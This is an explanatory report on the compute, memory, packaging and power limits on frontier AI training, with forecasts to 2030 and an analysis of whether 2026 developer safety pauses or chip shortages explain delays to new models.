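# Compute limits and safety pauses: what slows frontier AI training

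## How training a frontier model depends on chips, power and buildings

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and training one can take tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. When a developer trains or releases such a model later than outsiders expected, observers often disagree about whether the company lacked the computing power to go faster or chose to wait until the model was safer. In 2026 several developers gave safety as their reason, and some observers doubted them.

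Judging such a dispute requires knowing what resources training uses, where they come from and at what points a developer can stop it.

### Three uses for one pool of chips

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining sets the parameters. Software runs a passage through the model, compares the prediction with the word that comes next, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a run's total is its training compute. That total grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis by the research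 institute Epoch AI, gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a scoring procedure marks the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more pretraining compute still helps. A developer that postpones pretraining can therefore keep improving its existing models.

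Inference means running a finished model for paying customers or the developer's own staff. The compute it requires rises with the number of users and how heavily each one uses the model. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI hardware and policy, said in an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times the compute.

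The same kind of chip can do all three jobs, so chip time used to serve customers is not available for training. Heim prefers to divide the pool into research and development, and serving, because researchers use a great deal of compute just to test ideas. He cited reports that put research and development at about 60 percent. Epoch AI, in a forecast with the electricity research institute EPRI, estimated that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, experiments and inference, which would make research and development about two thirds. By both of these rough estimates, serving customers takes the smaller share.

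Pretraining works best on chips that sit close together on a very fast network, while inference spreads easily over many sites. A developer with spare chips in ten scattered buildings may therefore be able to serve more customers but still be unable to start a large pretraining run. That difference is shrinking. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

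### The supply chain, from processor to permit

Usable compute depends first on logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it has reason to expand cautiously. Heim says bluntly that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and could not keep it 80 percent busy.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips next to the processor that holds the model's parameters and delivers them quickly. NVIDIA lists its H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, with 80 gigabytes of HBM and a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second. Even at that rate, the processor can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive, so with ordinary, slower memory it would spend much of its time idle. Heim said that memory makers want to produce more but lack clean-room space,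 and that the few firms able to build the special factories have no free capacity.

Advanced packaging joins a processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one working unit, and the processor can't be used until this is done. In 2024, Epoch AI named packaging and HBM production, rather than processor fabrication, as the steps limiting output.

The packaged chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors, storage and network links. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips. A single chip doesn't have enough memory for a frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up about 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten H100s can hold, and training requires additional memory. Network switches connect thousands of servers into a cluster.

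A cluster needs a building with heavy electrical equipment and cooling. The building also needs interconnection, meaning that a grid operator must approve the large new user and physically connect it. Some developers try to avoid the wait for interconnection by generating power on site or contracting with a neighbouring power station, but both options have problems. Heim described gas-turbine makers as facing orders for many times their output after a decade of flat sales. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts (MW) from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities objected that the arrangement evaded shared grid costs.

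Permits are last in this list but are needed early, because a local or state authority has to approve the land use, the construction and often the on-site generators before much else can happen. Spending more speeds up some of the steps in this list much more than others. Epoch AI judged that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. Extra spending can't shorten that lead time to the length of a training run.

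### What makes a constraint binding

Chips, power and buildings can all be scarce at once, but usually only one of them limits training at a given moment. Economists call this the binding constraint, and only relaxing it raises output.

Take a developer that owns 130,000 chips and has a site with 170 MW of power. If each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts (kW), including its share of servers and cooling, then

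chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (site power ÷ power per chip),

which is the smaller of 130,000 and 100,000. Thirty thousand chips sit in storage. A further shipment from NVIDIA would add to the pile in the warehouse and to nothing else. Another 51 MW would put every chip to work, and from then on more power would be useless and chips would be the limit.

The example also shows why general talk of a "chip shortage" or a "power shortage" tells us little about a particular company. Two developers in the same market can face different limits, and those limits can change within months. Epoch AI and Heim named different limits, but both can be right because they were describing different years. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the growth of training runs up to 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. Heim said in 2026 that there was not enough memory at the time.

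### From operations to megawatts

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 25 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, on 200,000 H100 chips. Clusters of that size exist. Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 AI chips, according to an Epoch AI paper quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

NVIDIA advertises the chip's speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) at the 16-bit precision common in training. That figure is for calculations that use "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros when they fall in a regular pattern. NVIDIA states in its datasheet that the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from the shortcut, so the relevant rating is about 989 teraFLOPS.

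No cluster reaches even that, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some of them fail. A realistic share is 40 percent. The Llama run provides a check: Epoch AI's figures for it, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, imply about 41 percent. The calculation then runs:

- Each chip: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- The cluster: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 200,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
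- The run: 10²⁷ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 145 days.

NVIDIA rates the chip at up to 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for servers, networking and cooling gives 1.4 kW per chip, or 280 MW for the cluster. Epoch AI allows for a peak of 1.7 kW per chip, or 340 MW. Some of the gap may be the difference between peak and typical use, since rated power is a maximum and actual draw varies with the workload, as Epoch AI points out elsewhere. A developer would be prudent to secure 340 MW. At 280 MW, the whole run uses just under one terawatt-hour of electricity.

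A chip shortage makes such a training run longer or smaller, but seldom impossible. With 150,000 chips instead of 200,000, the same training would take about 193 days, roughly seven weeks longer. Developers' announced safety pauses last about as long, which is one reason an outsider cannot tell from the dates alone whether a shortage or a pause caused a delay.

Lower-precision training and newer chips can reduce the time or power a run needs. Training at 8-bit precision would double the H100's rated speed. At the same 40 percent utilization, the run would then take 73 days, or the original time with half the chips and half the power. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year. The ratio of site power to chip power, however, has hardly changed. For GB200 systems, a later NVIDIA generation, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 1.53 for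 the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. The site therefore has to supply 2.44 times the power the chips draw, almost exactly the ratio of 1,700 to 700 watts in the H100 estimate.

### Where a developer can hold a model back

A developer can stop at five points, and each stage draws on the pool in a different way.

| Point of the hold | What waits | What the stage uses |
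| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of pretraining | The next base model | The largest block of closely linked chips, with power for all of them, often for months |
| Reinforcement learning | New skills and behaviour in an existing base model | Chips to generate attempts and chips to update the model |
| Internal use | Work by the developer's own staff and AI agents | Inference chips, plus chips for the experiments that the model helps to run |
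| Limited release | Access for selected customers | Inference chips in proportion to a short customer list |
| Public release | Access for everyone else | The largest inference load, with peaks when most users are awake |

Developers used most of these points in 2026. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos Preview to some 50 organisations, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Within about a week, OpenAI paused the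 training of its most advanced models and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

Postponing pretraining frees a huge number of chips for other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, as it would have done anyway. A limited release saves serving capacity, so a company could choose one because it is short of inference chips or because it fears misuse. The 14-day wait is harder to explain by a chip shortage. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, and letting the model run for those purposes would be an odd way to save chips.

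### Shortage, training and cause

People who argue about why a model is late often conflate whether a shortage exists, whether it limits training, and whether it caused the delay. Each question needs different evidence.

Prices, delivery times and rationing help show whether there is a shortage. In March 2026, for instance, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reported reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Heim attributed this partly to companies preferring to ration access rather than raise prices. The limits are good evidence that demand exceeded serving capacity at the going price, but they are not direct evidence about the training cluster.

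Whether a compute shortage slows training depends on how the developer divides its compute. It can keep a training run at full strength and make customers wait, or serve customers first and slow the run. If research and development really takes 60 percent or more of the compute, most developers have some room to protect an important run by cutting experiments or service. OpenAI made such a choice when it began to close its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant Codex was surging. Evidence that a shortage slowed training would ideally include when the cluster had power, how many chips were running and what else they were doing.

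Identifying the cause of a delay means asking whether the training run would have started on time with more compute or without the safety concern. Sometimes neither change alone would have been enough. If a data center will not have power until January and security work will not finish until January either, removing one obstacle does not change the start date. A developer that cites only the security work gives a true but incomplete explanation. Amodei's wording allows for more than one reason, since he wrote that the delay was "primarily" to improve security and alignment.

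Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which pretraining begins. Without a record of the plan from before the announcement, an outsider cannot establish that there was a delay or how long it lasted.

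## What forecasting models say about limits on compute growth

Forecasters who estimate how much computing power could exist by 2030 tend to be more optimistic than those who estimate how quickly investors will pay for it. These estimates indicate how much slowdown an outsider should expect from supply limits alone, without any safety pauses.

### Why larger orders take longer

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow. Nobody knows how much revenue a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus alone cost nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait for the developer to train and sell a model, and see the returns before deciding on the next. It cites the disbelief that Sam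 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met when he tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024.

The length of each round depends on the lead time, which is the time between planning a model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimated it for six sizes of investment:

| What the developer has to arrange | Compute investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
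| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The more chips a developer wants, the longer it usually has to wait, because more has to be built first. Cloud companies already own the chips they rent out, so a customer can often get several hundred within days. A developer that wants tens of thousands has to buy them and wait for delivery. Meta waited six months for an extra 10,000. Hundreds of thousands usually require a new building, and a million or more may require over a gigawatt of power and perhaps a new power station, which has historically taken two to six years to build in the United States. An investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds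 of millions of chips. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so it would have to build new factories first.

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI could have a cluster worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Once Epoch AI allowed for longer lead times, the date moved back five years, to about 2035.

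The delays have to add up from one round of investment to the next to reach five years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds of 2.2x, each of which used to take a year. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2x is about a third of the way to 10x, so at one extra year per tenfold increase, each round lasts about a third of a year longer than the one before. The rounds then take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years. Together they bring the stock to about $770 billion in ten years instead of five, which is close to Epoch AI's result.

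The answer is sensitive to the length of the added wait. Epoch AI uses a central figure of about a year in most of the article but eight months in a passage on uncertainty, and it considers four months plausible. If each added wait is four months, the same five rounds finish only 1.7 years late.

The forecast is even more sensitive to the assumption that investors wait to see returns before funding more capacity. If a developer orders its next site before seeing returns from the last one, it can offset a longer lead time by ordering earlier, and capacity can keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns without waiting for deployment. Some investors already seem willing to commit far ahead. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's announced plan to spend $500 billion on infrastructure, although the announcement doesn't guarantee that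 all of it will be built.

The lead times are rough estimates. xAI finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years, well beyond the range in the table. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save. The estimate for a new chip factory is the hardest to apply to a single company, because a chipmaker builds for all its customers and one developer can get more chips by outbidding the others.

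The model also measures dollars spent, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, puts that improvement at about 1.5x a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 2.2x growth in spending would mean about 3.3x growth in operations.

Later figures do not yet show the predicted slowdown. In the reconstruction above, growth in OpenAI's spending should have dropped to about 1.8x a year in the first round. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, put the growth of compute spending in late 2026 at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. It also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The spending rates are averages over several years, so they could hide a recent slowdown, and the model's largest delays come after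 2027. Still, developers have so far expanded faster than the lead-time argument suggests.

### How large a training run could be by 2030

A year before the lead-time article, Epoch AI had set aside what investors would choose to do and estimated what was physically possible. It assumed that a training run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get hold of 10 to 40 percent of the relevant supply. These are its ceilings for a single run in 2030, in FLOP and as multiples of GPT-4's training compute:

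| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, median 9 × 10²⁹ | 5,000 to 250,000, median 45,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

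Considering the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be possible. The trend at the time led to the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six more years of 4x annual growth gives 2 × 10²⁹.

Epoch AI's power estimate left little room for a run of that size, which needs 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's training used 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower precision to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 GW. Epoch AI also expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the leading company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80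 percent of its share into one run, it would have 8 GW. The surplus of 2 GW depends on guesses about market share and everyone else's demand.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. They project that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, compared with 0.34 GW for the 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. They judge that American construction will probably support runs of about 10 GW. If investment continues, they think neither energy nor chip production is likely to stop compute from growing at current rates before 2030. However, the top of their projected range, from about 10 to 16 GW, exceeds the level they call feasible.

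Their figure for chips needs correcting. They write that chip production could allow a run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, above the 10,000 times that current growth implies. The study they cite appears to be Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which has the same 10 to 40 percent range they cite for one company's share of chips. That analysis gives a median of 45,000 times. Their number falls within its range and may be rounded to the nearest power of ten, but it is more than double the median.

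The 10,000-fold figure assumes that training compute grows 4x a year, but Bengio and colleagues put the actual trend at about 5x, which shrinks the margin further. Six years of 5x growth from the 2024 starting point gives 7.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 39,000 times GPT-4. Chip production would just cover that at the median estimate, but at the low end of the range it would fall short by a factor of almost eight, which is more than a year of growth at 5x.

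Two of their other projections are also hard to reconcile. One is that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits, and the other is that the present trend would bring roughly a 3,000-fold increase. At 5x a year, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes five. If the 125-fold figure covers the full five years, it implies growth of only 2.6x a year, a marked slowdown.

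Epoch AI's updated forecast, *AI in 2030* (September 2025), is that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Newer sales data support Epoch AI's 2024 chip forecast, which assumed that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and that each new chip would be 44 percent faster than the last year's. Together these give 1.9x to 2.9x growth in computing power a year, and the computing power of the chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

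Within one year, the same institute both predicted a slowdown and found continued growth feasible. These positions are compatible because a trillion-dollar cluster can be physically possible in 2030 but not be built until 2035 if nobody pays for it sooner. Bengio and colleagues also name future investment as a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain.

### What slower compute growth would do to capability

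In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. They measured capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent time horizon doubled about every seven months.

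Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a method that halves the operations needed is worth as much as twice the chips. Algorithmic efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

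Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work, so a 1 percent rise in compute eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 0.89 percent. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. (Growth here is logarithmic, so half of 9x a year is 3x.)

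The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported by the technology news site The Information, and assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. On that path, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend.

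Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away on the old trend takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight. The calendar dates are less reliable than the gaps between them, because they are extrapolated from a trend that ends in 2025.

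As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay nearly the same and only compute varies. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for models that used their compute inefficiently. They do not consider this decisive because it covers only two families, they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does, and the largest models gained somewhat less than the slope predicts. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay reaching a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

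The most debatable assumption is that compute alone drives algorithmic research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", where AI researchers speed up AI progress without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. With compute growing at 3x a year, the same formula gives a cut of about 41 percent. Including human researchers therefore reduces the effect only slightly, but the calculation does not cover millions of AI researchers.

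### Whether better algorithms can replace missing chips

Bengio and colleagues report that algorithms have become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year, so a developer short of chips might hope to compensate with better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors, 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, to get about 11x growth a year in "effective compute", meaning physical compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5x a year.

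Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running existing systems falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This would make today's abilities cheaper but not necessarily produce new ones, and they warn that more advanced systems may need much more compute.

A freeze in investment would cut compute growth from 3.75x to 1.5x a year. How much this would slow the frontier depends on whether better algorithms keep multiplying effective compute by 3 each year. If they do, effective compute would grow at 62 percent of its former logarithmic rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows too, because fewer new chips mean fewer experiments, and effective compute would grow at 31 percent of its former rate.

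*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides evidence for the second view. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress per year, but this paper attributes much of it to growth in compute. Some improvements save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones, so the measured gain rises as runs grow, even without new inventions. The paper estimates that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training data. The estimate relies on extrapolation from experiments, but if it is right, past algorithmic gains are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

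A related dispute is whether more researchers can compensate for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a company could offset a chip shortage by adding researchers. In an alternative model that accounts for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, they are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The paper cautions that its data on compute and wages are limited. The answer depends on whether a method tested in a small experiment also works in a very large training run.

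Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the effective number of AI researchers as inference compute multiplied by a factor for their quality. A compute shortage would therefore reduce both the number of effective researchers and the experiments they could run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when such AI labour can replace human labour. It leaves out experiments but notes that a lack of compute for them could hold back progress.

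*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists it as a weakness that the usual estimates assume an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale. Current data cannot show whether this is true, so for now it is safer to calculate a delay both with and without that assumption.

### Shortages and pauses in months of delay

Expressing both a shortage and a pause in months makes them comparable. Take two growth rates found in recent data, the 3x a year of OpenAI's compute spending and the 2.5x of newly sold computing power. A developer whose capacity triples every year has nine times its starting capacity after two years. At 2.5x it has 6.25 times, and it needs 28.8 months to reach nine. It is therefore about 4.8 months behind. In general,

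delay = planned time × (ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 − 1),

which comes to about 2.4 months for every year of the plan. A six-week pause costs about 1.4 months, once.

| When 3x growth would have reached the target | Delay from growing 2.5x | Delay from one six-week pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 year | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| After 2 years | 4.8 months | 1.4 months |
| After 4 years | 9.6 months | 1.4 months |

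The delay from a lower growth rate increases each year because every later expansion starts from a smaller base. A single pause delays the schedule once and doesn't change the growth rate afterward. The delay from slower growth exceeds the delay from the pause after about seven months, and over four years it equals that of seven six-week pauses. Pausing before every new model would, in effect, also lower a developer's growth rate.

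Even 1.4 months may overstate the delay from one pause, because new chips keep arriving while training is paused. At 3x a year, capacity grows by about 13 percent in six weeks. If the developer can connect the new chips to the same cluster, a 145-day run takes 128 days, and the model is finished about 25 days late instead of 42.

The effect of slower compute growth on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, which is disputed. If it does, in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, a capability due in two years arrives 4.8 months late. If algorithms improve 3x a year regardless, effective compute grows 7.5x a year instead of 9x, and the delay is 2.2 months.

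All these figures are for total compute capacity, only part of which goes to training. Epoch AI says its lead-time argument applies mainly to a developer's whole stock of compute, and that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share. Whitfill and colleagues, drawing on an estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024, assume that training takes only about a tenth of the total. From that starting point, if training compute grows 5x a year while the stock grows 2.2x, training would take 23 percent of the stock after one year and 52 percent after two, and it would exceed the whole stock before the end of the third. A developer that is 4.8 months behind on capacity can therefore still start its next large run on time by cutting back experiments, though it may have fewer new methods to use in the following run.

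## What supply data show about chips, packaging and memory

Forecasts of compute growth depend on how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and a shortage of advanced logic silicon, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging is enough to limit output. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging. They used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic silicon. Manufacturers don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI reconstructed them from company accounts and analysts' reports.

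### How analysts estimate chip supply

Epoch AI starts with what chip designers earn. It divides their AI chip revenue by an estimated average price to get a number of chips, then works out what those chips required. For silicon,

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging).

Manufacturers cut dozens of processors from a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. The number of chips is the least certain figure because companies report revenue for whole divisions. When NVIDIA sells two generations at once, a wrong guess about the mix makes the estimated count wrong.

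Chip revenue also lags the use of components. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a chip uses silicon about ten weeks before it is sold, and memory and packaging about eight weeks before, so Epoch AI shifts demand back to match. It also adds chips that NVIDIA and AMD had built but not sold. When the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China, in April 2025, NVIDIA wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Valued at production cost, that stock amounts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Those chips had used memory and packaging that could have gone into chips for American developers.

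Epoch AI converts these amounts into shares of world totals, each of which it estimates differently. For silicon, it divides TSMC's revenue by a price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue from 3 nm, then its main leading-edge manufacturing process, was $8.01 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. The average price varies by customer and over time, but SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, arrived at a similar 385,000.

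Epoch AI estimates TSMC's packaging capacity during each year by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. Those estimates rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. If most of the new capacity came late in the year, the straight line overstates supply in mid-2025 and makes packaging look less scarce than it was.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, though both figures are often estimates. It checks the results against annual market totals from the memory maker Micron, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Because Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, a wrong assumption about the price per gigabyte changes a chip designer's apparent share of the market.

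Epoch AI later revised its 2025 figures to about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of packaging and 10 percent of advanced logic. Part of the change comes from the period it counts. The original study compared chips produced for 2025 with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. The newer estimates for calendar 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers, and 12 percent of the smaller total is about 10.5 percent of the larger one. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the four designers' share of HBM at 95 percent. Errors of this size matter for a single quarter, but they are much smaller than the difference between 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced logic.

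### Which step limits production

AI chip designers are almost the only buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, so they would use most of both even in a glut. Their high share therefore does not prove a shortage. It is better evidence of how much supply a designer can take from other industries. In 2025, a designer that needed more silicon could outbid makers of phones and PCs, but one that needed more HBM had few buyers to outbid except other AI chip designers.

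Suppliers' reports and quarterly estimates give better evidence of shortage. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, while TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said the capacity was sold out. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Meanwhile, their share of HBM rose from 64 percent in late 2024 to 97 percent in late 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron sold their entire output for the year.

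Chip designs caused part of that climb. NVIDIA's B300, which made up most of the company's sales by late 2025, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80. Export controls also contributed. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). American restrictions then closed that market, which left more memory for American designers.

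The 97 percent figure is probably too high. Epoch AI assigned all of NVIDIA's unfinished chips to the last quarter of 2025, but NVIDIA counted them in late January 2026, so some of their memory should count toward 2026. The direction is more certain, because Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. However, putting more memory on each chip would raise that share even without a shortage.

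Silicon was easier to get in 2025 partly because most AI chips still used TSMC's older 5 nm family of processes. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity early that year, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By late 2025 they ran near or above their planned capacity, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. In 2026, NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm.

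*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, because they exclude the 5 nm family and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. They imply that AI companies will soon have little 3 nm silicon left to take from phone makers. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided enough memory and packaging were available.

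Sources disagree on whether silicon or memory was scarcer in 2026. Chiam and colleagues ranked 3 nm silicon as the scarcest, followed by memory. In May, Epoch AI said memory was scarcer but expected silicon to become a more serious limit over the next few years. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because Chiam and colleagues expect that designers who obtained extra silicon would quickly run short of HBM.

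Chiam and colleagues describe packaging as "tight but easing", partly because TSMC has no reason to build more of it than its 3 nm output can fill. Google may be an exception, since CNAS reports that a packaging shortage led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. Later estimates fit the lower number better. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, up 65 percent from the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Adding Epoch AI's projection of about 440,000 for the first quarter brings the nine-month total to about 1.7 million, so reaching even three million would require fourth-quarter shipments about 60 percent higher than the third quarter's.

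NVIDIA, by contrast, had reserved large volumes of silicon early, as TrendForce noted in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. A chip designer's supply depends on what it ordered and when, as well as on global production capacity.

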